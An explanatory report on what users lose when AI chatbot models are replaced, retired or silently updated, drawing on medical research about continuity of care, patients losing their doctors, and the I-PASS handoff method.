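# Replacing and Retiring AI Models: Continuity of Care for Users

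## What changes for a user when a model is replaced, and what continuity of care means

AI companies regularly replace the models behind their chatbots. The model is the trained system that produces the answers, and the chatbot is the product built around it, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The chatbot usually keeps its name when the model changes. Someone who wants a recipe or a spreadsheet formula may welcome the new model. Other people use a particular model for emotional support, companionship or daily work, and a replacement can take away something they relied on. Medical researchers have long studied a similar disruption as a loss of continuity of care, which is the degree to which a patient's care is connected over time.

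Suppose an ordinary user on ChatGPT's free plan spent the late summer of 2026 talking through a separation with the default model, GPT-5.6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began moving free accounts to GPT-6 Luna on 8 October. When she opens the app that evening, her old conversations are still there. The new model can mix text with visuals and interactive elements, and it can begin an answer before it has finished thinking. She has to try it to find out whether it will discuss her marriage the way the old one did.

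### What the user is talking to

What feels like one conversation partner is really several parts, and the company can change most of them separately.

- The weights are the numbers that training fixes. They largely determine what the model knows and how it writes, and people usually mean the weights when they speak of "a model". A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of them.
- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. It can shift a personality by itself. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list as a system prompt update.
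- Stored memory consists of facts about the user that the software keeps and supplies to the model in later chats. Users can add instructions of their own about how they want it to respond.
- Chat history is the transcripts, which ChatGPT can also draw on.
- Safety filters check what goes into or comes out of the model and can block a reply or stop a conversation.
- A router decides which model answers a message, sometimes overriding the user's choice. Usage limits can have a similar effect: in July 2026 OpenAI changed the fallback model that answers once a user has hit a limit, and that model does not appear in the menu at all.
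- Voice often runs on a model of its own. ChatGPT's voice mode stayed as it was when OpenAI withdrew the text model GPT-4o in February 2026, then moved to a new model in July. People who speak to ChatGPT and people who type to it therefore meet their disruptions on different dates.

An ordinary chatbot's weights do not change as it talks with someone. Its information about a user is stored as text, so a company can give all of it to a different model overnight. OpenAI tells users in *What to expect when models change* that earlier conversations and the background they have shared can carry over, while tone or style may change.

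### Five kinds of change

A model is retired when users can no longer reach it. The announcement beforehand, usually with a date, is called a deprecation. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations and the customized versions of ChatGPT that users had built moved to newer models by default.

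A company can keep a model's weights after retiring it. GPT-4o stayed available to developers through OpenAI's programming interface, and Anthropic has publicly committed to preserving the weights of its released models, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* notes. Neither necessarily gives users back the model they had. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, traced the versions of GPT-4o and found that the newest dated snapshot was from November 2024. OpenAI kept updating the model inside ChatGPT after that, and it removed developers' access to the later version four days after the retirement. Anyone who then switched to the programming interface got an older version of GPT-4o than the one they had used in ChatGPT.

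In an announced version swap, as in the October case, a new model replaces the old one under the same product name. The old model may remain available in a settings menu for a while, as o3 and GPT-4.5 did for paying users before OpenAI retired them.

A silent update is one that users learn about afterwards or never. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at two settings, and mistakenly reduced it at the "Extended" setting too. OpenAI restored the "Extended" setting on 4 February and explained the mistake in a release note dated that day. For 25 days, people who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it. This kind of change doesn't require new weights, and it is the hardest kind for users to prove.

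Routing can change the model in the middle of a conversation. Wu recounts that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system might switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure meant to have the models best at handling acute distress answer those messages. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. A year later OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers from its quick model to its reasoning model, but it kept switching for safety purposes. For someone who uses the chatbot for support, the model is therefore most likely to change when she is upset. That may still be the right policy if the second model handles distress better.

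Closure ends the whole service, as happened with Soulmate, a companion app (a product built for an ongoing social or romantic relationship with an AI character). A company can also close one product but keep its users' accounts. When OpenAI announced the end of its Atlas web browser in July 2026, it gave a month's notice and warned that bookmarks, open tabs and browsing history would not transfer automatically, but ChatGPT conversations stayed where they were.

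| Kind of change | What the user loses or may lose | What normally survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | The weights she was using, and any system prompt written for them | Memory, instructions and transcripts; voice, if it runs on another model; the service's router and general filters |
| Announced version swap | The default weights, sometimes the look of the answers | The same stored text; sometimes the old model, for those who look for it |
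| Silent update | Any single part, such as the prompt, a filter or a time setting | Everything else, including the model's name |
| Mid-conversation routing | The chosen weights, for one message or more | Memory and transcript; the chosen model, which can return later |
| Closure of the service | Every part she could reach | Whatever she exported, and any data the company keeps available |

When a model is replaced, the user's written record usually survives unless the service closes. A complaint that "it forgot me" may therefore be literally false and still describe a real loss. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika described the chatbot after a major update as "gone" or "someone else". This perception, called identity discontinuity, is different from losing information, and health researchers made a similar distinction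 two decades ago.

### Continuity in medicine

*Continuity of care* (Haggerty, Reid and colleagues, 2003) gives the standard definition of the term. Three Canadian health research and policy bodies commissioned the work because doctors, nurses and mental health services were using the term to mean different things. The team found 2,439 documents, reviewed 583 and settled on two conditions, that the care concerns an individual patient and that it extends over time. Even when both are met, continuity exists only if the patient experiences the care as connected and coherent, so a clinic with excellent procedures can still fail to provide it.

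They found three forms of continuity in every discipline. Informational continuity means using past events and personal circumstances to fit current care to the person. Management continuity is a consistent approach to a health problem that adapts as the patient's needs change. Relational continuity is an ongoing therapeutic relationship with one or more clinicians. Patients experience these as the sense that a clinician knows what happened before, that different clinicians agree on a plan, and that someone who knows them will look after them in future.

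The importance of each form of continuity varies by setting. Primary care emphasizes the relationship with one doctor, while nursing emphasizes passing on information. In mental health care, the relationship is typically with a team, which is also expected to keep in touch with the patient. Haggerty and colleagues note that written records tend to cover the medical condition, while knowledge of a patient's values and preferences usually builds up in the clinician's memory. Much of that knowledge is lost when the clinician leaves.

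Measurement has been narrower than the definition. The commonest index is the share of a patient's visits that go to the usual doctor:

usual-provider index = visits to the usual doctor ÷ all visits

*The association between continuity of care in the community and health outcomes* (Dreiher, Comaneshter and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a patient who makes eight visits to doctors A, B and C in the order AAAABBBC. Four of the eight visits are to A, so the continuity index is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.50. Researchers often count 0.70 and above as high continuity, and *Does a policy that requires adherence to a regular primary care physician* (Golan-Cohen, Blumberg and colleagues, 2021) uses the same threshold.

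The usual-provider index ignores the order of visits. Dreiher and colleagues compare two patients who see doctors A and B in the orders AAAABBBB and ABABABBA, and both score 0.50. A sequential index, which measures how often a visit is to the same doctor as the one before, gives the first patient 6 out of 7 (0.86) and the second 1 out of 7 (0.14). If each letter is a model and each visit a conversation, the first sequence is a single model replacement and the second is a router that switches models often. A user could surely tell the two apart, even though their usual-provider scores are the same.

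The index is also a poor measure of how care feels. In England it correlates at only 0.62 with patients' reports of seeing the doctor they prefer, according to *Less continuity with more complaints*. Kartikapallil, Caicedo Arroyave and colleagues (2026) reviewed 180 papers in *Continuity of care in UK primary care* and found that researchers rarely assessed informational or management continuity. The clinical evidence is therefore mostly about seeing the same person again.

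Medicine is an imperfect standard of continuity for judging an AI service that changes models twice a year, because many patients don't consistently see the same doctor. *Continuity of Care in General Practice in Australia* covered people with at least four visits in two years and found that only about a third made 70 percent or more of their visits to one doctor. In the English survey, the share who usually saw their preferred doctor fell from 69.8 percent in 2011 to 35.4 percent in 2023.

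### Carrying the idea over to AI

| Form of continuity | In medicine | Nearest AI counterpart | After a typical model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Records and knowledge of the patient's circumstances | Memory, custom instructions and transcripts | Mostly survives, though the new model may use it differently |
| Management | A shared, adaptable plan for a health problem | Consistent handling of an ongoing problem, such as insomnia, debt or a long piece of writing | Uncertain: the new model may give different advice from the same history |
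| Relational | The same clinician, or a stable small team | The same persona, with the manner the user has come to know | The part most at risk |

This mapping is an analogy that needs testing against evidence from AI users. It fits informational continuity best. Golan-Cohen and colleagues point out that central electronic records already let doctors maintain continuity of information when a patient sees different physicians, and an assistant's memory serves much the same purpose. Replacing a chatbot may even lose less information than replacing a doctor, since a chatbot keeps no private memory of the user that would vanish with it.

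Relational continuity is harder to preserve. The user has learned which questions the old model got wrong, when to push back, and what she could safely tell it, and no export can transfer that knowledge. Losing the use of it is a trust reset, similar to what a patient goes through with a new doctor. But Haggerty and colleagues also describe an implicit contract in primary care, in which the patient offers loyalty and the doctor takes clinical responsibility in return. Most assistants are not clinicians and take on no such responsibility. OpenAI says that even ChatGPT's health feature, which can connect to medical records, is meant to support medical care, not replace it. If a study finds that patients do worse after losing a doctor, the cause could be lost treatment as much as the lost relationship, and in that case we could infer little from it about someone who has lost a chatbot.

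### How many people this concerns

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey from May 2026 by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, provides the broadest recent count. It found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the past six months. Press accounts have repeated the figure as the share who turn to chatbots for personal matters, which is an overstatement because the seven qualifying purposes included "to amuse or entertain themselves". Of these users, 66 percent had used AI for entertainment, 38 percent for advice on personal matters, 20 percent when lonely and 9 percent for romantic chat.

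*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller numbers for a narrower question. In this February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 10 percent used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship. These figures better show how many people use a chatbot for something like care, though both surveys cover only the United States.

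Most of this use happens on general assistants. In the Elon group, 83 percent had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and 8 percent had used Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. Model changes in ChatGPT therefore affect far more of these people than changes to any specialist app.

The Elon survey also asked the group how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Thirty-six percent would not miss it at all, 40 percent would miss it a bit, and 24 percent, or about 6 percent of American adults online, would miss it a lot. The question was about losing AI altogether, and losing one model that was replaced right away would probably trouble fewer of them.

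## What happens to patients whose doctor leaves

When doctors retire, move away or change jobs, their patients have to find someone else or go without. In 2023, 4.41 percent of American primary care doctors stopped billing Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, according to *Trends in Physician Exit From Fee-for-Service Medicare*. Economists have used such departures to measure how losing a familiar doctor affects patients. A doctor's departure resembles the retirement of an AI model in that the patient doesn't choose the change and usually can't reverse it.

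### Why continuity scores can mislead

*Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees, 2025) notes that an extensive literature links low continuity of care to hospital stays and deaths. This doesn't show that continuity protects patients, because illness itself disrupts continuity. Among Medicare patients in *Essays on the Institutional Design of Health Care Markets* (Sabety, 2020), the sickest quarter of each doctor's patients made 8.1 primary care visits a year and saw 4.1 different doctors, while the rest made 5.5 visits and saw 1.4 doctors.

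A patient who makes eight visits to four doctors can score at most 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63, on the usual-provider index, below the 0.70 mark for high continuity. Her illness may have caused both her low score and her higher risk of dying, and seeing one doctor for all eight visits might not have helped her. Researchers can adjust for age and recorded diagnoses, but records never fully capture how ill a person is.

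### How an event study of departures works

Doctors usually retire for reasons unrelated to any one patient's health, so a retirement can serve as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that separates people into groups much as an experiment would. Researchers usually analyze it with an event study, which tracks patients in the months before and after the doctor leaves. Sabety's version has six steps.

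1. She finds doctors who disappear from Medicare's billing records or reappear in a different area. Those who disappear are 59 on average, so most of them probably retired.
2. She assigns each patient to the doctor he or she saw most often two to three years before the departure. Visits in the final months would be a poor guide, because some patients have already left by then and the doctor may have passed the sickest ones to a colleague.
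3. She pairs each departing doctor with a similar one who stayed, matching on sex, age, type of training and number of patients. This gives 10,437 pairs and 627,647 patients.
4. She counts time from the departure, which becomes month 0, and gives the doctor who stayed the same month 0 as the one who left.
5. She checks that the two groups of patients were following the same path well before the departure. If emergency visits had already been climbing faster in one group, the departure could not explain the gap.
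6. She compares the changes in the two groups:

effect = change among patients whose doctor left − change among patients whose doctor stayed

Suppose emergency visits go from 70 to 77 per 100 patients in the group that lost a doctor, and from 70 to 74 in the other group. The estimated effect is 7 − 4, or 3 extra visits per 100 patients. The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups, such as a bad flu season or a year of aging. Repeating it for each month or quarter shows whether the effect fades.

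The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if no doctor had left. A doctor who quits because the clinic is failing would violate that assumption. Sabety therefore looked for waves of other departures around the same date and found none. She also found no significant effect on injuries, which losing a doctor shouldn't cause.

### Medicare patients: fewer visits and more emergencies

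Sabety (2023) reports in *The value of relationships in healthcare* that deaths rose by 4 percent after patients lost a long-standing doctor. Emergency visits also rose by 4 percent, and hospital admissions by 3 percent. These increases were larger for patients who had been with their doctor longer.

In the 2020 version, about 4.5 percent of patients died in a year, and losing the doctor added 0.19 percentage points, a 4 percent rise. Among 100,000 patients who lost a doctor, that is about 190 extra deaths in the following year, or one for every 530 patients. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 30 to 350 extra deaths. Sabety's 2020 abstract gives a smaller figure, about 50 per 100,000, but that is a projection of deaths from missed vaccinations and screening.

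The patients' behavior suggests how losing a doctor might harm them. They made 0.92 fewer primary care visits a year, a drop of 17 percent that lasted at least four years. They made 0.53 more visits to specialists, mostly ones they already knew. Over those four years, they were only 10 percentage points more likely than patients whose doctor stayed to start seeing a new primary care doctor. Specialists took over only some of the preventive care, and patients had 6 percent fewer flu vaccinations and about a fifth fewer annual check-ups. Emergency visits and admissions rose only in the first year.

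Sabety had earlier worked with Anupam Jena and Michael Barnett to study Medicare patients whose primary care doctor left. According to I.M. Matters' *Losing a primary care physician led to more use of specialty, urgent* (2020), they matched 169,870 patients whose doctor left with 189,600 whose doctor stayed. Primary care visits fell by 18 percent in the first year and specialist visits rose by 6 percent, and NEJM Journal Watch notes that the differences persisted in the second year. Physician's Weekly also reports 3.1 percent more emergency visits, 17.8 percent more urgent care visits and $189 more spending per patient per year, though the spending estimate could be as low as $30 or as high as $347.

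The effects were larger when the departing doctor had worked alone, leaving no colleague who had already met the patients. Those patients made 21.5 percent fewer primary care visits and 4.4 percent more emergency visits, and their spending rose by $260. Sabety's 2020 breakdown shows a similar pattern. Emergency visits rose by 6.1 percent where the whole clinic closed, by 4.6 percent where it stayed open but doctors mostly saw their own patients, and by 2.3 percent where doctors shared patients as a team.

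Deaths do not fit this pattern. The estimated rise was 0.10 percentage points where the clinic closed and 0.22 points in both kinds of clinic that stayed open, though these estimates are too imprecise to rank. Still, if losing the relationship caused the deaths, we would expect the largest rise where patients lost the most. The estimates don't show this, which is a reason to trust the finding on emergency visits more than the finding on deaths.

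The cost to Medicare is also uncertain. In 2020, Sabety estimated it at $16,052 for each departing doctor, while Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens to Medicine Without the 'Good Doctor?'* puts the published estimate at roughly $46,000.

Patients value their relationship with their doctor, whether or not it improves their health. When a doctor moved to a new clinic within 300 miles, 38 percent of the patients followed. Those who had to travel went an average of 66 miles each way.

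### German patients: a new doctor within months

*The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization and Some Implications* (Monsees and Westphal, 2025) followed 383,502 German patients of 7,376 general practitioners who stopped practicing between 2012 and 2016. The patients found a new doctor fairly quickly, after 1.1 quarters on average, or a little over three months. If the trouble in America were simply that patients had no doctor, a quick replacement like this should solve it.

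Every patient in this sample eventually lost a doctor, and Monsees and Westphal compared those who had already lost theirs with those who had not yet. This avoids comparing the patients of doctors near retirement with the patients of younger doctors. They measured changes from a baseline 18 months before the departure, because patients began to leave gradually about six months before the doctor stopped practicing.

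Before their doctor left, about 70 percent of patients saw a general practitioner in a given quarter. That share fell by 6 percentage points right afterward, then settled about 4 points below its old level. Staiger found a similar relative drop among patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Since most of the Germans had a new doctor by then, the lasting drop must be at least partly due to the new doctor or the new relationship. The doctors who took these patients on had about 7 percent more patients than before and ordered fewer blood tests.

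Recorded diagnoses jumped in the first quarter after the change, probably because new doctors were writing down conditions that patients already had. After that, new diagnoses fell for 12 of the 20 conditions in the study, including heart failure and diabetes. Monsees and Westphal think missed illness is a more likely explanation than the harmless one, that new doctors with good records needed to test less, because visits and tests both stayed down for years. Some prescribing may have improved, since the new doctors gave fewer antibiotics and more ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drug that doctors tend to underuse.

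Emergency hospital stays rose by about 6 percent in the first year. Admissions that good outpatient care can prevent rose by 16 percent from a very low base of 0.3 percent of patients per quarter, but that increase had faded after 18 months.

Monsees and Westphal found no increase in deaths, and neither did a Swiss study they cite. These results contradict Sabety's less than they seem to, because her patients were 71 years old on average and the Germans were 52. If 1 percent of a younger group died each year, a 4 percent rise would mean 40 extra deaths per 100,000 people, which is much harder to detect than Sabety's 190. The German sample also included only people with continuous insurance from 2010 through 2019. Someone who died in 2014 would not qualify, so unless the mortality analysis relaxed that rule, it could not have picked up many deaths. A small rise in deaths is therefore plausible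 for elderly Americans but unproven for other patients.

### When patients keep the same clinic

In Medicare and in Germany, patients who lost a doctor often lost a practice too. Schwab (2023), in *The Value of Specific Knowledge*, studied patients who generally lost only the doctor. The American military runs its own clinics for service members' families, and it sometimes sends the clinics' doctors overseas. It doesn't choose which doctors to send based on how well their patients are doing. The patients normally keep the same clinic, electronic record and insurance, and the system assigns them another doctor.

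Their use of physician services, which Schwab measured in the units that insurers use for billing, still rose by 3 to 5 percent. The chance of a referral to a specialist rose by 1.7 percentage points, especially in fields where the right diagnosis is less certain, and most of these referrals were to specialists the patient had not seen before. Many healthy patients showed no effect, while use rose by 20 percent or more among those who most needed someone to coordinate their care. Losing a relationship appears to do some harm even when the paperwork is in order, and most of that harm falls on a minority of patients.

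Losing a doctor is less disruptive in Sweden, where primary care centers employ several doctors along with nurses and other staff, and patients stay registered with their center when a doctor leaves. Ellegård and colleagues studied 21,737 patients in the southern region of Skåne who lost their main doctor in one of 323 departures. These patients had established relationships with their main doctors, whom they had seen at least once a year for three years and on 74 percent of their doctor visits.

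The researchers compared patients whose doctor had left with two other groups. Comparing them with patients at centers that no doctor had left shows the total effect of a departure. Comparing them with patients at the same center who had never seen the departing doctor isolates the effect of losing the relationship, because both groups had to cope with a short-staffed center.

Patients whose doctor left saw doctors about as often as before, compared with both patients at other centers and other patients at the same center. Their nurse visits rose compared with the first group but not the second, which suggests that busy staff were passing work to nurses. Their phone calls with doctors fell by 0.27 a year compared with other centers and by 0.17 compared with the same center, so losing the relationship may have reduced their contact with doctors. Ellegård and colleagues regard the phone and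 nurse results as tentative. They conclude that a doctor's departure has little effect on how much care patients use when the practice, rather than one doctor, provides continuity.

These patients may also have been used to changes of doctor. *GP turnover in a multiprofessional team-based primary care system*, a study of Swedish primary care centers, puts average yearly turnover among doctors at 30 percent, mainly because of temporary staff, and at about 15 percent for permanent doctors in public centers.

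The result was quite different when whole primary care centers closed in Skåne. Lund University's *Closures of primary care practices lead to reduction in doctor visits* describes Linn Mattisson's doctoral research on twelve closures. Patients' visits to doctors fell by 15 percent and stayed down for at least two years. The fall was largest among people who had used little care and had no chronic disease. Neighboring centers took in many of the displaced patients, and those centers' existing patients then saw doctors less for up to a year.

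### Denmark and the case for fresh eyes

A familiar doctor can also get used to a patient and stop looking for new problems. *Discontinuity in Care* (Simonsen, Skipper and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of this in Denmark, where changing doctors is unusually smooth. When a practice closes, local government must make sure each patient can choose between at least two open practices within 15 kilometers. Records move to the new doctor automatically unless the patient objects.

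After a closure, patients were 30 to 60 percent more likely to start drugs for high blood pressure, high cholesterol or diabetes. That is 25 to 100 more people in treatment for every 10,000 who changed doctors. Primary care visits did not fall.

Simonsen and colleagues then asked whether the new doctors simply prescribed more to everyone. They estimated each doctor's prescribing habits from patients who had moved between doctors before the closures, and used them to predict how much prescribing would rise. New use of statins, which lower cholesterol, rose by 24 percent, and about 20 points of that came from changing doctors rather than from the new doctors' habits. Aarhus University's *Getting a new physician could be good for your health* describes this as the benefit of fresh eyes, because a new doctor does a routine check and finds a condition the old one had missed.

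This is good evidence that a change of doctor can help, though starting a drug doesn't necessarily mean living longer. Part of the gain may also come from leaving a doctor who was winding down their practice. The Danish researchers don't advise anyone to switch doctors based on their results, because they studied only changes that patients had not chosen.

Emergency care also rose in Denmark, by 5 to 10 percent in the first two years, and the disruption accounted for all of it. Timing can matter too, because a closure that only makes one patient's blood test overdue can interrupt care that another patient needs immediately. Freget compared Danish mothers whose practice closed during the nine months after conception with those whose practice closed in the nine months before it. Closures after conception had a small to medium harmful effect on birth outcomes.

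Whether a change helps also depends on the new doctor. The economists Itzik Fadlon and Jessica Van Parys compared Medicare patients who moved to different kinds of doctors after their own doctor left. The quality of a patient's care changed with the quality of the new doctor, and the difference lasted for years. However, Schwab cites Medicare research by Kwok in which the cost of switching outweighed the effect that differences between doctors' styles had on spending.

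### Why the results differ between health systems

| Setting | Study | What patients had after the departure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Medicare | Sabety | Free choice of doctors, but no automatic replacement | Fewer primary care visits; more emergencies and deaths |
| Germany | Monsees and Westphal | Free choice of doctors, but no automatic replacement | Lasting fall in visits and diagnoses; no rise in deaths |
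| US military | Schwab | Same clinic and record, with a new doctor assigned | Use of care up 3 to 5 percent |
| Denmark | Simonsen and colleagues | Guaranteed access to a new doctor; records sent on | More chronic illness treated; more emergency care |
| Sweden, one doctor leaves | Ellegård and colleagues | Same center, staff and record | Almost no change in doctor visits |
| Sweden, whole center closes | Lund University | A new center to find | 15 percent fewer doctor visits |

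The effect of a doctor's departure varies most clearly with whether someone arranges the next doctor. Ellegård and colleagues note that departures seldom reduce the use of primary care where patients get a new doctor automatically, but that patients who have to find their own tend to go less often. A shortage of doctors doesn't explain this, since Sabety found similar falls in parts of America with many primary care doctors and parts with few, and the German patients found new doctors quickly.

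Medicare patients can see any specialist without a referral, so someone who has lost her primary care doctor can keep seeing a cardiologist, who may overlook her flu vaccination. Danish patients normally need a family doctor's referral to see a specialist, which gives them a strong reason to meet their new doctor.

These comparisons mix different countries, ages and research methods, so they can suggest causes but not prove them. The contrast within Skåne is more convincing because the region and the health system are the same. Patients' use of care there changed little when one doctor left a center that stayed open, but changed a lot when the center closed.

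### What could carry over to AI

When a doctor leaves, the new doctor may know less about the patient, the patient may trust the new doctor less, or the patient may stop coming. AI models differ from doctors in all three respects.

#### Lost knowledge of the patient

Schwab separates knowledge that is easy to write down, such as a blood pressure reading, from knowledge that isn't, such as whether a patient will take a daily pill. He retells a story about a doctor whose long-time patient seemed depressed. The doctor knew the man was fond of his dog, asked about it and learned it had died. The doctor suggested getting another dog instead of prescribing medication, and the symptoms went away.

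A chatbot's notes about the dog would normally pass to the next model with the rest of the user's stored text, but the new model might not bring the dog up. Handoffs between doctors, which also depend on written summaries, are a closer comparison for that problem.

#### Lost trust

A patient who doesn't yet trust a new doctor may say less or push for a specialist's opinion. Either could explain the extra referrals in Schwab's data, but so could the new doctor knowing less about the patient. The data don't show which explanation is right, and none of the departure studies here measured trust directly. Users could easily lose trust in the same way when an AI model is replaced. Research on therapists who leave is more useful on this question because researchers asked patients about the relationship.

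#### Dropping out of care

Retiring a model is most like a doctor leaving a Swedish center, since a replacement is usually available the same day. Closing a companion app is more like closing the center itself, and we should most expect people to end up without a substitute in that case.

However, people who stop using a chatbot don't miss vaccinations, prescriptions or tests as a result. The 4 percent rise in deaths that Sabety found therefore can't be used to estimate the harm from retiring a model, even as a rough upper limit.

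Some of the Danish benefit might carry over to chatbot users. A new model that reads six months of conversations about a marriage could question something the old one had accepted. But the Danish doctors had blood pressure readings and blood tests, while a chatbot often has only the user's own account.

#### What these studies cannot measure

Insurance claims and health registers record visits, drugs, diagnoses and deaths, but not grief or loneliness. A Swedish patient who was miserable about losing her doctor but kept her next appointment would count as unaffected. When an AI model is retired, misery may be most of the harm to people who used it for company, and the studies of departing doctors provide almost no evidence of how much to expect.

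The method is also hard to apply to AI. Doctors leave one at a time, so researchers can compare their patients with similar patients whose doctor stayed. When a company retires a model for everyone on the same day, there is no comparison group. A gradual rollout could provide one. If OpenAI moved free accounts to GPT-6 Luna on different days in October 2026, in an order unrelated to how people used the chatbot, it could compare users who had already moved with users who were still waiting. Before moving the first account, it would need to ask both groups how they were doing.

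## Information lost at handoffs, and trials of ways to prevent it

Hospital patients change doctors much more often than people with a family doctor do. The doctor who treats a patient during the day goes home in the evening, and a colleague who may never have met the patient takes over. Clinicians call this transfer of information and responsibility a handoff. The medical record stays with the patient, so a handoff resembles a model replacement in which the user's saved memory and transcripts all survive. Even so, the next doctor often doesn't learn what they need to know.

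### What goes wrong

Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, studied a simulated Friday night at Geneva's university hospitals. Thirty doctors each took over four patients, answered a nurse's calls about two of them and two new ones, and then handed all six to a colleague. Three senior doctors had agreed on the essential facts about each patient, which made two measurements possible:

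completeness = essential facts passed on ÷ all essential facts

relevance = essential facts passed on ÷ all facts passed on

On average, the doctors mentioned 52 percent of what the experts considered essential (completeness), and 37 percent of what they said was on the experts' list (relevance). Supervisors did no better than residents (doctors still in specialist training), despite having 6.5 more years of experience on average. Some of the gap may reflect honest disagreement, since another panel of experts might have drawn up a different list.

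In 54 percent of handoffs, the doctor said nothing about what might go wrong next, though this overstates the problem because the experts listed no such warning for three of the eight cases. In three of the other five cases, only 27 to 36 percent of doctors gave a warning. Doctors also rarely checked that they had understood what they were told. When they received their first four patients, all of them asked questions, but only one repeated the information back, and only for one patient.

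Doctors can also be unsure who is in charge. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) read 74 safety reports from the orthopedic departments of two American trauma centers. Forty percent involved a breakdown in communication between hospital staff. The most common problems were confusion about which clinician was responsible during a transfer (22 percent) and inadequate handoff information (17 percent). In a survey of 56 staff, 73 percent said important information was sometimes or often lost at shift changes.

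### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS, a mnemonic for the five parts of a handoff, is the best-studied method for preventing these failures. Suppose a surgeon has just repaired a young man's broken shinbone, and pressure could build up dangerously in his leg muscles overnight.

- Illness severity tells the next doctor whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", someone who could get worse. This man is a watcher.
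- The patient summary explains why he came in, what has happened since and what the plan is.
- The action list sets out what the next doctor has to do, such as examining the leg at certain times.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning covers what might happen and how to respond. If his pain gets worse despite medication, the night doctor should examine the leg at once and call the surgeon.
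- Synthesis by the receiver means that the night doctor repeats the main points and asks questions, which gives the day doctor a chance to correct any misunderstanding.

Severity comes first so that the listener knows how worried to be. In Geneva, 97 percent of handoffs began with the patient's history instead, and in about half, severity came at the end.

Hospitals that adopt I-PASS usually do much more than teach the mnemonic. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, a computer course, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback and a campaign to change the hospital's culture. Most studies of I-PASS therefore can't separate the effect of the five-part format from that of the training and attention that came with it.

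### The nine-hospital study

The main evidence for I-PASS is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), which covered 10,740 admissions to nine children's units in the United States and Canada. The researchers counted errors at each hospital for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and counted again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched patients' records and collected daily error reports from residents. Two doctors then decided whether each incident was an error and whether it had harmed the patient, without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

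| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23 percent fewer |
| Preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30 percent fewer |
| Adverse events that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | No significant change |

Preventable adverse events fell by about one for every 71 admissions. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, almost the same as before.

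An important weakness of this design is that, unlike the studies of departing doctors, it had no comparison group. If the hospitals were becoming safer for other reasons, I-PASS would look more effective than it was. The nurses also knew which period they were in, and might have looked less hard for errors after the training.

The steady rate of unpreventable events is somewhat reassuring, because less careful searching should have lowered that rate too. The results at individual hospitals are less reassuring, since errors fell significantly at only six of the nine, even though written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine. Medication errors, the most common type, did not fall significantly.

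### Better handoffs without clearly better outcomes

The developers later took the program to 32 hospitals and to doctors who treat adults. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) found that harms from poor handoffs fell by 47 percent. Major harms fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year, and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3. But the residents reported these harms themselves, after months of coaching on how to prevent them, and the study again had no comparison group. Six of the authors hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training, though the study was designed before the company existed, and statisticians with no ties to the company analyzed the data.

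Stenquist and colleagues adapted I-PASS for orthopedic surgery and examined 705 written handoffs. Eight of the nine elements they tracked had improved 18 months later. They then compared 1,012 patients from before the change with 972 from after it, and found no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium. The sample was less than a fifth the size of the nine-hospital study's, and many things besides handoffs affect whether a patient returns to the hospital. The orthopedic team couldn't afford nurses to count errors directly, so I-PASS may have prevented errors that didn't affect these outcomes.

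Randomized trials would be more convincing, but AHRQ found only two of I-PASS, and neither showed a significant effect on patients' outcomes. One took place in six Argentine pediatric intensive care units, which adopted I-PASS in random order, so some were using it while others waited. Staff followed the format much more closely after adopting it, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 hospital days both with and without it. The margin of error runs from a 26 percent fall to a 34 percent rise, which just excludes the 30 percent fall in the nine-hospital study.

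AHRQ still concludes, with moderate certainty, that I-PASS probably improves outcomes. It argues that many of the outcomes in the randomized trials, such as length of stay, were not sensitive enough to show a benefit. That argument is weaker for the Argentine trial, which counted preventable adverse events, although from medical records rather than daily staff reports. Intensive care units may also be so careful already that a better handoff adds little. At the time of AHRQ's review, almost all the evidence of better outcomes came from the program's developers. Pham, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Study*, have since reported fewer adverse events when residents used I-PASS for spoken handoffs.

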